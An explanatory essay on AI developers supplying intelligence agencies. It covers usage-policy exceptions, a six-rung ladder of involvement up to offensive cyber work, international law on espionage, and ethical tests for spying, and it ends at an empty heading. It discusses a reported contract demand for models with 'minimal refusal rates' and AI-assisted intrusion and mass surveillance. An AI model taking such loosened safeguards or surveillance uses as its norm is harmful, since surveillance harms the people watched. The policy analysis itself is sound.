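# Should AI developers serve intelligence agencies, including their own government's espionage?

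## What do intelligence agencies do, and what can an AI developer supply?

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that gather information about foreign states, armed groups and hostile spies, much of it in secret, and interpret it for policymakers. In the past few years they have become customers of the companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can read, translate and summarise text and write computer code. Some of the agencies' ordinary work conflicts with the companies' own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the published terms for everyone who uses Claude, forbids breaking into computers without the owner's authorisation, building tools to intercept communications, and tracking people's movements or messages without their consent. Intelligence agencies routinely do all of these things.

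In August 2026 a senior official of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Two months earlier, parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

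A developer's usage policy is its published rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's lets the company write separate contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the agency's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. A contract term that lets a chosen agency do what the usage policy forbids to others is a government exception. The contracts themselves are seldom public. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, describes the policies as vague and often changing, which keeps the leadership's options open. OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021, but that ban ended in 2024. Small differences in wording can matter a good deal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One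 Good AI Company in Trump’s America* pointed out that OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave a government free to do any monitoring that the law authorises.

### Espionage and its neighbours

Espionage is a method of secretly obtaining information that another state or organisation wants to keep from the collector. Foreign intelligence is a category of information, regardless of how the government obtained it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) describes it as information relating to "the capabilities, intentions, or activities of foreign governments", foreign organisations or foreign persons, or to international terrorism. An analyst who reads a foreign ministry's press releases produces foreign intelligence without spying on anyone, so a developer that announces its support for "foreign intelligence" has not said whether it supports espionage.

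Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying by others. The statutory definition also includes work against sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreigners. Much of it is defensive, but catching a spy usually means watching somebody at home, so it overlaps with domestic surveillance, a government's monitoring of people within its own jurisdiction. The standard American cautionary example is the CIA's surveillance of anti-Vietnam War activists. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a study for the Congressional Research Service, lists the exposure of that surveillance among the controversies that led Congress to investigate the agencies in 1975 and then set up permanent intelligence committees.

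Covert action differs from all of these because its purpose is to change something. US law defines it as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role, and expressly excludes activity whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The CIA's part in overthrowing Iran's elected government in 1953 is a classic case. A covert operation may have very public results but hides its sponsor, as when an agency secretly pays for a newspaper campaign. This distinguishes it from a clandestine operation, which hides the act itself, such as copying a ministry's files overnight.

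An offensive cyber operation means breaking into another party's computers to copy information from them or disrupt them. It can fall on either side of that line, because the entry technique is often the same for both purposes and the operator may decide later what to do with the access.

### The intelligence cycle

Agencies describe their work as a loop. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides it into planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination.

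Planning, or tasking, begins outside the agencies. The president, the National Security Council and the major departments decide what they need to know, and officials turn those needs into requirements for collectors, according to the intelligence community's guide, *How the IC Works*. A language model can help by searching earlier reports and listing what the agency already knows and what it still needs to find out.

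Collection, the step where espionage happens, ranges from reading foreign magazines to recruiting agents, photographing bases from orbit and intercepting communications and other electronic signals (signals intelligence). A model could write code to break into a computer system, draft a convincing message to a possible source in that person's own dialect, or identify which intercepted channels deserve attention. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, was using AI to improve "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control".

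Processing means decrypting, transcribing, translating and sorting raw material so that a person can read it. Language models suit this stage best, since ordinary companies buy them to transcribe, translate and sort, and an agency with more recordings than its linguists can get through has an obvious use for them.

Analysts then judge what the material means. A model can connect reports, draft an assessment or argue against the draft, but it can also make errors in fluent prose that a hurried reader may miss. The analysis itself can be intrusive, even when nothing new is collected. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive observed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble those scattered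 records into a picture of any person's life.

In dissemination, the agency delivers the result to whoever asked for it, and a model can rewrite one report for readers with different needs and clearances. The readers' questions then start the cycle again. In practice, the steps don't always follow this order. Analysts ask collectors for more information, and policymakers sometimes see a raw intercept before anyone has analysed it.

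### The agencies and their legal titles

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* counts 18 members of the US intelligence community. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the rest, are independent. The other 16 belong to six departments, with nine in the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The CIA collects foreign intelligence, largely through human sources, and has historically led covert action. The NSA handles signals intelligence, protects the government's own communications and carries out computer network operations. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign militaries, the National Reconnaissance Office runs spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets imagery and maps. The FBI's intelligence branch, part of the Justice Department, works mainly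 within the United States.

The NSA is in the Defense Department partly because American signals intelligence grew out of Army and Navy codebreaking. President Truman put the agency under the Secretary of Defense in 1952, whereas Congress had created the CIA in 1947 to serve the president directly, outside any department. The NSA still has a military job. Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, describes the NSA as a combat support agency as well as a member of the intelligence community. An AI developer's contract with "the Department" could therefore cover the country's largest eavesdropping service unless the text excludes it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) excludes it in an update, which states that the NSA and the Department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement.

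Other countries divide intelligence work differently. Britain has GCHQ for signals, MI6 for espionage abroad and MI5 for security at home. France has the DGSE abroad and the DGSI at home. Israel has Mossad, the domestic service Shin Bet and the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200. China's Ministry of State Security handles both foreign espionage and counterintelligence at home, and the military has its own intelligence services.

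American officials classify secret operations under two titles of the U.S. Code. Title 10 provides much of the legal framework for the armed forces, and Title 50 for the intelligence community. "Title 50 authority" is shorthand for a particular chain of command, source of funding and set of overseers. The president must sign a written finding for a covert action under Title 50, and the congressional intelligence committees must generally be told beforehand. Under Title 10, the Defense Department usually tells the armed services committees about a secret operation after it has begun, often as one item in a briefing on a larger campaign.

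DeVine gives several reasons why the two are hard to tell apart. The Secretary of Defense holds powers under both titles. The definition of covert action exempts "traditional military activities", some of which are secret, and the Defense Department labels other operations that look much like covert action "operational preparation of the environment". Suppose a team enters a foreign air-defence network and copies its configuration. If the NSA does this to inform the president, it is intelligence collection under Title 50. If Cyber Command does it ahead of a possible strike, perhaps with identical keystrokes, it may be military preparation under Title 10.

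Military lawyers have tended to see the overlap as a problem with congressional oversight more than with the operations. Wall (2011) argued that the titles are "mutually supporting, not mutually exclusive", and that anything done under military command on the Defense Secretary's order is a military operation, however its overseers in Congress label it. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2024) argued that cyber operations remove the distinction between intelligence and military operations, and proposed confirming the military's power to collect cyber intelligence, overseen by the armed services committees. Whoever is right about oversight, a developer that agrees to support "intelligence" but not "military operations" lets the customer decide what the promise covers, because the customer chooses the label.

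### A ladder of service

Much of this work takes place on classified networks, which the government keeps separate from the public internet and opens only to people with security clearances. This separation makes it harder for a developer to enforce its rules. Anthropic has a team that monitors ordinary use of Claude and can suspend users who break its rules, but it cannot simply read what an analyst types into a classified system. OpenAI says it addresses this by serving its classified customer only from the cloud, with its own safety software running and cleared employees involved. It still concedes, in its July 2026 principles for national security work, that its view of what happens in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

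A developer's support can range from a telephone call to a team of engineers. Most of it falls into six levels, from least to most involved.

1. Sharing warnings about hostile hackers. The developer passes on what it knows about attackers, and no agency touches its model. Developers have such knowledge because attackers use their products: Amodei wrote that Anthropic had shut down cyberattacks, sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, that tried to abuse Claude. Rudd described a voluntary programme in which more than a hundred companies exchange expertise with Cyber Command. The exchange helps companies close holes in their systems. By Rudd's account it also helps the Command to act against the attackers, so even this rung has an offensive side.

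2. Office use. Staff summarise policy papers, draft reports and look things up. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Wants to Raw Dog the Latest AI Models* reported that a version of ChatGPT does this on a Defense Department platform with roughly 3 million users, and that officials were pressing to bring such tools onto classified systems.

3. Translation and analysis of material already collected. In 2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions to its usage policy for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" by selected agencies. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military moves so that diplomats have time to act. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. A developer on this rung takes no part in the spying, though it does make the spying more worthwhile,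 since an intercept that nobody has time to read is worth little.

4. Models adapted to refuse less. Developers train their public models to decline dangerous requests, and an analyst who pastes in a captured bomb-making manual may get a refusal. Anthropic built a separate version, ClaudeGov, for the intelligence community. How far such adaptation should go is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed it as the signed version and then withdrew the confirmation; OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, took the words to mean "little or no safeguards". They could also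 describe a model that will discuss the manual and still won't improve the bomb. A refusal rate on its own can't settle which, because it leaves out what the refused requests were.

5. Finding software flaws. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about can be repaired or used to break in, and the work of discovery is the same. Anthropic's public policy therefore turns on permission: customers may hunt for flaws in systems they own or have authorisation to test. An intelligence agency hunting in a foreign government's software has no such permission and will not ask for it. The NSA is an especially hard customer to classify here, because it both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw in a widely used program serves either purpose.

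6. Engineers helping with offensive cyber operations. Here the developer supplies people who know how to get the most from the model, and they work on the customer's targets. Amodei lists "cyber operations" among the uses of Claude in national security agencies, which establishes that the model is there and leaves open what the company's staff do. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for purposes that include military intelligence. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told him that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department. Building a tool alongside the customer is still a step short of joining a break-in. OpenAI's principles don't rule that step out: they decline to exclude intelligence operations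 or offensive military ones as a class, on the ground that the same capability can count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context.

These uses are ordered by how closely the developer takes part, which is a poor guide to how much harm results. An agency can use a translated phone call to choose a missile target, while a software flaw found for the NSA may end up being fixed, which protects everyone who runs the program. The uses are also hard to separate in practice, because the same general-purpose model on a classified network can edit memos and write intrusion code. To prevent a model supplied for office work from being used for intrusion, the developer has only the contract, the model's own refusals and whatever monitoring the agency allows.

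## Does international law permit espionage?

No general treaty forbids or allows espionage in peacetime. Where there is no treaty, international lawyers look for custom, meaning a consistent practice among states together with a belief that the law requires or entitles them to follow it. Nearly every state sends spies abroad and imprisons the ones it catches at home. But governments seldom defend their own spying in legal terms, and when an operation comes to light they usually deny it or decline to comment. This leaves little evidence of what they believe the law allows, so it is hard to establish whether custom permits espionage.

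Germany has both protested against foreign spying and carried it out. In 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel learned that the United States was monitoring her communications, and she said that spying among friends was "simply not done". Her government later told the senior US intelligence official in Berlin to leave, and Germany and Brazil took a resolution on digital privacy to the UN General Assembly. In 2015 it emerged that Germany's own foreign intelligence service had spied on European ministries and companies at the NSA's request, as Lubin (2020) recounts in *The Liberty to Spy*.

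### Three views of the law

The view that international law permits espionage is based on a case about a shipping accident. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that no rule gave Turkey the power to do so, but the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled in 1927 that France had to point to a rule against it. Lawyers took from this ruling the *Lotus* principle that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. On this view, states may spy because no rule forbids espionage as such.

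Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way in 1991, when it found no agreement or custom on the subject. Some lawyers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same lack of rules. Afsheen Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, argued in 2007 that espionage, which is built on treachery, could never be reconciled with international law, which is built on good faith, and he advised other scholars to find another topic.

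Those who think espionage is unlawful can quote the *Lotus* judgment too. The court said that, unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". A state arguably does this when it sends an agent to photograph documents in a foreign capital. In an essay for a 1961 conference on the Soviet Union's shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane, the American international lawyer Quincy Wright called espionage illegal intervention in another state's affairs. A Dutch court had reached a similar conclusion in 1949.

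More recently, Russell Buchan and Iñaki Navarrete have argued that sovereignty, diplomatic law and human rights law apply to spies as they do to anyone else acting for a state, and that states have never created an exception. They say states would have to claim such an exception openly, which they don't do when they hide their spying and deny it. Lubin replies that secrecy comes in degrees. States hide the details of their operations, but everybody knows that they spy, and he thinks an open secret of that kind can shape customary international law.

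Sovereignty is now a stronger ground for illegality than intervention, because intervention requires coercion. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) defines coercion as an intention to deprive the target state of control over matters such as taxation, policing or foreign policy. Quietly copying a ministry's files doesn't force the ministry to do anything.

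Lubin takes a position between the two, arguing that states have a right to spy, but only of the weak kind that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld called a liberty. A state with this liberty does no wrong by spying, but other states have no duty to let it spy, as they would if it had a claim-right. Its target may jam the signal, expel the diplomat or jail the agent. On this account, Germany could coherently protest about espionage while also engaging in it.

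The liberty has limits, because Lubin derives it from other rights, above all self-defence. Spying must serve either the spying state's national security or international stability. He lists four abuses:

- spying for an official's personal ends, as when a Czech prime minister's chief of staff had military intelligence follow his wife in 2012
- spying in order to commit an internationally wrongful act
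- spying to enrich companies
- spying to exploit a former colony

He leaves covert action and election interference outside the right altogether.

Lubin's account describes how states behave well, but it would be difficult to enforce. Legality depends on the spy's purpose, which is usually secret, and Lubin accepts that the complaining state would have to prove it. "National security" can also be interpreted broadly. Lubin cites Sweden's signals intelligence statute as evidence that a legislature can define the term precisely, and the statute does list eight permitted purposes. But the eighth covers foreign actions and intentions that matter to Swedish foreign, security or defence policy, which would include most of what a foreign ministry wants to know.

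Christopher Baker's functional argument (2004) gives a reason why states might want to tolerate some spying. A government will hesitate to sign a disarmament treaty if it can't tell whether the other side is cheating. Espionage lets it check, which allows some agreements that would otherwise fail. The United States and the Soviet Union applied a version of this idea in their 1972 arms-control treaties, which protected "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites, from interference. Simon Chesterman, another scholar of intelligence law, observed that such clauses turn a mere liberty to spy into a claim-right, since the target takes on a duty not to obstruct. Baker's reasoning is persuasive for monitoring missile silos, but much less so for reading a trade negotiator's email, where spying helps one side gain at the other's expense.

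Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, has looked for limits on spying that governments might accept. In *An International Legal Framework for Surveillance* (2015), she proposed that they apply procedural rules from their domestic surveillance laws to spying on foreigners. This would regulate how agencies spy without banning espionage. Agencies would publish the rules they follow, limit the reasons for collecting data, review authorisations periodically, delete data after a fixed time and answer to an independent body. If enough states did this, the rules might become customary international law. The proposal's main advantage is that agencies already know how to work under such rules.

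### Breaking in from home

Much of this debate developed around agents who crossed borders. An agency that breaks into a foreign server from its own headquarters sends nobody abroad, so it is harder to argue that it has violated the target's territory.

The usual starting point is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study by international experts convened by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Under Rule 32, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations*, peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method used may. Most of the experts thought that an agent who enters a country and plugs in a USB stick loaded with spyware violates its sovereignty. They saw no violation in intercepting messages crossing the spying state's own territory. They judged remote break-ins by effects such as physical damage, lost functionality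 or interference with the work of government, which copying files normally does not cause.

Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that requiring damage adds a condition that sovereignty has never had. A foreign aircraft that crosses a border without permission breaks the law even if it damages nothing. When a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, American officials called its mere presence a clear violation of sovereignty and international law. Terry also points out that the target state's own police would often need a court order to read the same data, so a foreign agency that reads it is exercising governmental power in the state where the server is, even if the hacker is elsewhere.

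The African Union's Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted a common position on January 29, 2024 that treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. The union speaks for 55 states and had reason to care, because Chinese agencies reportedly spied on its headquarters for five years through a computer network that China had paid for. France also holds that an intrusion can be unlawful without causing harm. Austria was more cautious in its 2024 position, saying that cyber espionage "may" violate sovereignty, including when the victim is a company. Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* reports that China and Costa Rica have made related arguments, while Canada, New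 Zealand and the United States hold that pure espionage does not violate international law.

In its June 2025 update, New Zealand again accepted that sovereignty applies in cyberspace but denied that every unauthorised intrusion breaches it. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reported that Thailand and South Korea published positions around the same time that affirm sovereignty more broadly. Britain has the most restrictive view of sovereignty and does not accept that it is yet a separate binding rule in cyberspace. ComplexDiscovery reported that 17 NATO allies had issued national positions by early 2026, but that count is a poor guide to opinion on spying, since most of the positions Just Security surveyed in 2024 didn't mention it.

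Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, thinks custom is moving towards the African Union's view. China and Russia pose a problem for this argument, since both invoke sovereignty while other governments accuse them of violating it on a huge scale. Kurosaki replies, citing the ICJ's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, that a state that breaks a rule and denies doing so leaves the rule intact, because it has not claimed that the conduct is lawful. That is a fair reply about states that deny their violations, but the United States, Canada and New Zealand openly say that pure espionage breaks no rule. While states with large intelligence services reject the ban, it is too early to call it settled law.

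AI developers have their own stake in this question. A thief can copy a model's weights, its trained parameters, without damaging anything. Under the Tallinn experts' approach, a foreign agency that stole an American model's weights would probably not violate American sovereignty. Britain's approach would make the theft of a British model even harder to call unlawful under international law. Kurosaki calls it a paradox that governments now describe AI systems as national security assets but have kept the law permissive so that their own agencies can break into other countries' networks. A developer that relies on the permissive view to justify its work for the NSA must accept that the same view covers a foreign service's theft of its weights, although the theft would still be a crime under American law.

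### Rules for embassies, wars and private lives

Some treaty rules restrict espionage whether or not international law prohibits it in general. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes embassies, their archives and their correspondence inviolable, and requires diplomats to obey the host country's laws. Bugging an embassy therefore breaches the treaty, and so does running spies from one. Austria interprets this protection as also barring remote access to an embassy's computers.

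States break these rules constantly. The United States and Britain reportedly spied on Security Council delegations before the 2003 vote on Iraq. When Congress debated a new surveillance law in 1978, the administration answered doubts about bugging embassies by listing countries that had bugged American ones, and argued that such a common practice could not violate the convention. Lubin finds this argument fairly persuasive. Craig Forcese, a Canadian scholar, thinks spying on diplomats is common but still a breach. His reading seems better, because the convention's text is clear and governments have not amended it. In practice the penalty is mild. The host country declares the diplomat *persona non grata* and sends him home, and his government often expels someone in return.

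The law of war is more explicit about spies than the law of peace. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a belligerent may use spies, and its enemy may punish those it captures, but only after a trial. A soldier who scouts in uniform is not a spy, but one who gathers information in disguise can lose prisoner-of-war status. If he gets back to his own army and the enemy captures him later, it can't punish him for the earlier spying. This is close to Lubin's liberty, because the state does no wrong by sending the spy, though the spy bears the risk.

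Human rights law protects people from some forms of spying, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to people abroad. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that the United States has ratified, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy or correspondence. Another article obliges each state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long read this to mean that both conditions must hold. On that reading, the covenant does not protect a Brazilian whose messages the NSA collects in Brazil. New Zealand calls the reach of these duties over people abroad "currently unsettled". Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, criticizes successive US administrations for sidelining the covenant's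 right to privacy, and says that national security exceptions weaken most other agreements that might help.

### What courts have decided

International courts have rarely had to rule on espionage, since few states will bring a case that exposes their own methods. Timor-Leste came closest to getting such a ruling. It had begun an arbitration against Australia over a treaty on oil and gas in the Timor Sea, alleging that Australian agents had bugged its cabinet offices during the negotiations. On December 3, 2013, Australian agents seized documents and data that Timor-Leste said included correspondence with its lawyers about the arbitration.

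Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice for emergency protection. On March 3, 2014, the court ordered Australia to keep the seized material sealed and to make sure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage, both by twelve votes to four. By fifteen votes to one, it also ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. According to the court's press release, *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), a right to confidential legal advice "might be derived" from the sovereign equality of states, because the parties to a dispute must be able to settle it on equal terms. Australia had promised to keep the material away from officials working on the dispute, but the court thought a risk remained because Australia had left open some uses for national security.

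The order was provisional, so the court only had to find the claimed right plausible. The two states settled before it could decide the case, and it never ruled on the alleged bugging. The order still gives governments a reason to treat an opponent's legal advice as off limits during a dispute. An agency that gave such advice to a language model to summarize would be using the kind of material the court ordered sealed.

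The European Court of Human Rights has gone further, though only for the 46 states that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which the United States has not joined. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures that Britain's GCHQ was intercepting the communications of millions of people in bulk. In May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber found violations of the rights to privacy and free expression. It said the system lacked "sufficient 'end-to-end' safeguards" against abuse, as quoted in *UK* (2021), a statement by Amnesty International, one of the applicants. A minister had approved the warrants when an independent body should have, and the warrant applications did not have to state the kinds of search term that analysts would use.

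Under the judgment, states may still intercept communications in bulk if they have independent authorisation at the start, supervision throughout and review afterwards. The court also accepted Britain's rules for receiving intercepted material from foreign services, which disappointed campaigners.

In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), an American in Florida and an Italian living in Berlin complained that GCHQ might have intercepted their messages. According to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom’s bulk interception* (2023), Britain's only defence was that people outside its territory were outside its jurisdiction for this purpose, and it accepted that there would otherwise have been a breach. Seven judges unanimously rejected this defence, reasoning that the interference with privacy happens where the agency intercepts, searches and examines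 the messages, which in this case was Britain.

This reasoning matters for AI because agencies would use language models to search and examine messages. If a European agency runs a model on intercepted messages in its own country, the people who wrote them may have rights under the convention wherever they live. The ruling helps less when the agency hacks someone's laptop abroad, because more of that interference takes place outside the agency's country.

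### Lawful under whose law?

Some government contracts let the customer use a model for any lawful purpose, which nearly always means lawful under the customer's own law. For an American agency, the relevant rules include Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, which Irion cites as authority to intercept the communications of non-Americans abroad. Neither requires the consent of the country where those people live, and the interception is usually a crime there. An operation can therefore comply with the contract while breaking the target country's laws on espionage and computer intrusion.

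A finding that international law permits espionage would not close this gap. The German court that found no breach of international law in 1991 was hearing an espionage prosecution. Proof that he had worked under an agency's direction would not help an engineer either. New Zealand's statement sets out the general rule that a state is responsible for the acts of people under its direction or control. That rule makes the state answerable to other states but does not change the engineer's own criminal liability. Unlike an intelligence officer with an embassy post, he would ordinarily have no diplomatic immunity.

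The United States indicted officers of China's People's Liberation Army for hacking in 2014, and has since charged private contractors too. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese firm that it accused of breaking into email accounts and websites for Chinese security agencies. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, whose prosecutors say he hacked for Shanghai's state security bureau while working for a private company. China has begun to respond in kind. In April 2025 police in Harbin issued a wanted notice for three people whom they named as NSA operatives.

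An American engineer who stays at home has little to fear from a Chinese or Russian warrant, since the United States would not hand him over. He may have to avoid travelling to those countries and to others that might extradite him. Many extradition treaties exclude political offences, which traditionally include espionage, but a prosecutor can charge the same conduct as ordinary computer crime. The risk also exists in friendly countries: German law makes it an offence to work for a foreign intelligence service against Germany, even if the service belongs to an ally.

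An employee's legal risk depends on their work and location. An employee who maintains a translation tool would be hard to connect with any one operation. An engineer who helps adapt a model to break into a specific ministry's network looks much more like an accomplice. Employees at a developer's offices in the target country may be the most exposed, because the local police can reach them whether or not they knew about the contract.

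## Can spying be justified, and does that justify supplying it?

An act can be lawful, or at least not clearly unlawful, and still be wrong. In *Perpetual Peace*, a 1795 sketch of how states could end war for good, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that spying was always wrong. His sixth article forbids states at war to do anything that would make mutual trust impossible once peace came. The article names assassination, poisoning, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting the enemy's subjects to treason, and his explanation adds the use of spies.

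Kant reasoned that warring states have no judge above them, so they must either reach an agreement or fight until they destroy each other. To agree, each side needs some confidence in the other's character. Spying undermines that confidence because it exploits other people's dishonour, and rulers who start spying in wartime continue in peacetime. He called such methods "infernal arts". Kant allowed states to abolish standing armies gradually, but he wanted the ban on spying to apply at once and without exceptions.

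Suppose a democracy sees its neighbour moving troops to the border, and its signals intelligence agency can read the messages of the neighbour's foreign ministry. If the agency bribes a cipher clerk for the key, it does exactly what Kant condemned, but if its mathematicians break the cipher at home, they corrupt nobody and only his argument about trust still applies. Cold War arms control counts against that argument, because it depended partly on spying. The argument is stronger between allies, who have more trust to lose.

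### Tests borrowed from the ethics of war

Most recent writers accept that spying does harm and ask when the harm is justified. Many of them borrow from just war theory, the centuries-old debate about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Auten (2016) reports in *Just Intelligence, Just Surveillance, & the Least Intrusive Standard* that Michael Quinlan, once the senior civil servant at Britain's Ministry of Defence, applied the theory to intelligence in a 2005 lecture. Quinlan separated the decision to collect intelligence from the choice of methods, as just war theory separates the decision to go to war from the way it is fought.

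Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, drops that separation because agencies collect all the time, in peace and war alike. He would test each operation on its own. David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and the political scientist Mark Phythian offer a similar list in their book *Principled Spying*, which they summarise in Zócalo Public Square's *Can Spies Be Ethical?*. The combined tests give these results for the ministry's messages:

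| Test | Requirement | Reading the ministry's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A threat serious enough to justify the harm of collection | Troops at the border probably suffice |
| Legitimate authority | Approval by someone who answers to the political community, at a level that rises with the risk | A minister or judge signs, and overseers can see the file later |
| Right intention | No hidden political or economic aim | The agency may look for attack plans but may not pass the ministry's trade position to exporters |
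| Necessity, or last resort | No less harmful method would work | Satellites can show tanks but not what the government intends to do with them |
| Proportionality | Expected gains outweigh the harm | Diplomats lose some privacy and relations may suffer, but a warning could save many lives |
| Discrimination | Legitimate targets kept apart from everyone else | Officials who handle war plans are fair targets, but visa applicants whose letters sit on the same server are not |
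| Reasonable prospect of success (not in Bellaby's list) | Evidence that the operation will produce what it is for | Doubtful if the generals keep their plans from the diplomats |

The operation passes most of these tests fairly easily. Just cause is harder to establish, because an agency often reads a ministry's messages to find out whether a threat exists. Bellaby proposes a "ladder of escalation", in which an agency starts with methods that do little harm and moves to more intrusive ones only if the results give it grounds for suspicion. Here the troop movements are those grounds. A quiet border would offer none, so an agency that applied the test literally would have to give up a good deal of routine collection.

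American rules contain a version of the necessity test. Executive Order 12333 requires agencies to use the "least intrusive collection techniques feasible", but Auten explains that this requirement applies only inside the United States or against U.S. persons abroad, chiefly citizens and permanent residents. It therefore does not protect the foreign diplomat.

Quinlan also set limits on methods. He thought an agency could accept secrets from a volunteer, and perhaps tempt someone into giving them up, but could not use violence or blackmail against people it has no right to harm. The agency could therefore take the cipher key from a clerk who offered it, but could not get it by threatening to expose his affair.

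Critics object that the comparison with war makes spying too easy to justify, since talk of emergencies lowers the bar for methods that agencies mostly use in peacetime. The comparison also fails because war should be a last resort, while a government ought to look for signs of an attack early, so that it may not have to fight. For intelligence, "last resort" can only sensibly mean the least harmful method that will work. *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions*, a 2024 book, finds significant limitations in the whole approach, although it accepts that spying can be permissible and even obligatory.

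### When spying is a duty

The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre argued in *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022) that governments are sometimes obliged to spy. In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law* (2024), she restated her view that espionage is justified only as a means to stop violations of fundamental moral rights, and only if it is necessary, proportionate and likely to work. When it meets those conditions, it can be a duty. The idea that rulers should spy is old. Her college, All Souls, notes on its page about her research that the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu called a ruler who refused to use spies, for example because they cost too much, "completely devoid of humanity".

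Cécile Fabre's argument begins with a right to secrecy. A political community needs some secrets to keep its members safe and let them govern themselves, so spying on it always needs a justification. According to Parry's review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, she accepts two kinds. The people under surveillance may have lost the right by contributing to an unjustified threat to others, for example by planning an unprovoked attack, or a much greater good may override it.

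A government that chose not to gather intelligence would fail its own citizens and soldiers, and Fabre thinks it would fail foreigners as well. She imagines leaders who gather no intelligence on an area where their drones operate, although they know civilians will die as a result. These leaders wrong both the civilians and the drone operators, whom they lead into killing innocent people.

The same interception would be wrong if the state reading the messages were planning the attack and wanted to know whether its victim suspected it. In *Spying through a Glass Darkly*, Fabre makes an exception for an aggressor that spies to avoid hitting civilians, but a reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that this will matter much in practice. All of these cases involve the same technical work and differ only in purpose.

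Omand objects that an intelligence officer often can't know whether her government will put the information to just ends. Fabre replies that the officer may go ahead if, in her best professional judgement, the danger of failing to save lives is greater than the danger of furthering a wrong. Omand prefers to rely on a written code and democratic oversight. Fabre agrees that states should have these where they can, but she doesn't think official authority is essential in principle. She thinks Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist at Siemens, was right to give the British embassy in Oslo details of his country's military electronics in November 1939, even though nobody had authorised him. But Mayer knew exactly what he was handing over and to whom, while a company that can't see the operations it supports has to rely much more on the people who authorise them.

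According to Parry, Fabre holds that only a human observer can violate someone's privacy, so software that scans millions of messages and shows an analyst a few of them leaves most people's privacy intact. Her main objection to mass surveillance is that biased systems put its burdens on groups that are already disadvantaged. The claim about privacy was easier to accept when software mostly matched search terms. A language model can read every message and write a profile of each sender, and an officer who reads the profile learns much of what the messages contained. Fabre noted in 2024 that AI may be giving agencies the analytical capacity to watch whole populations.

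### What the supplier answers for

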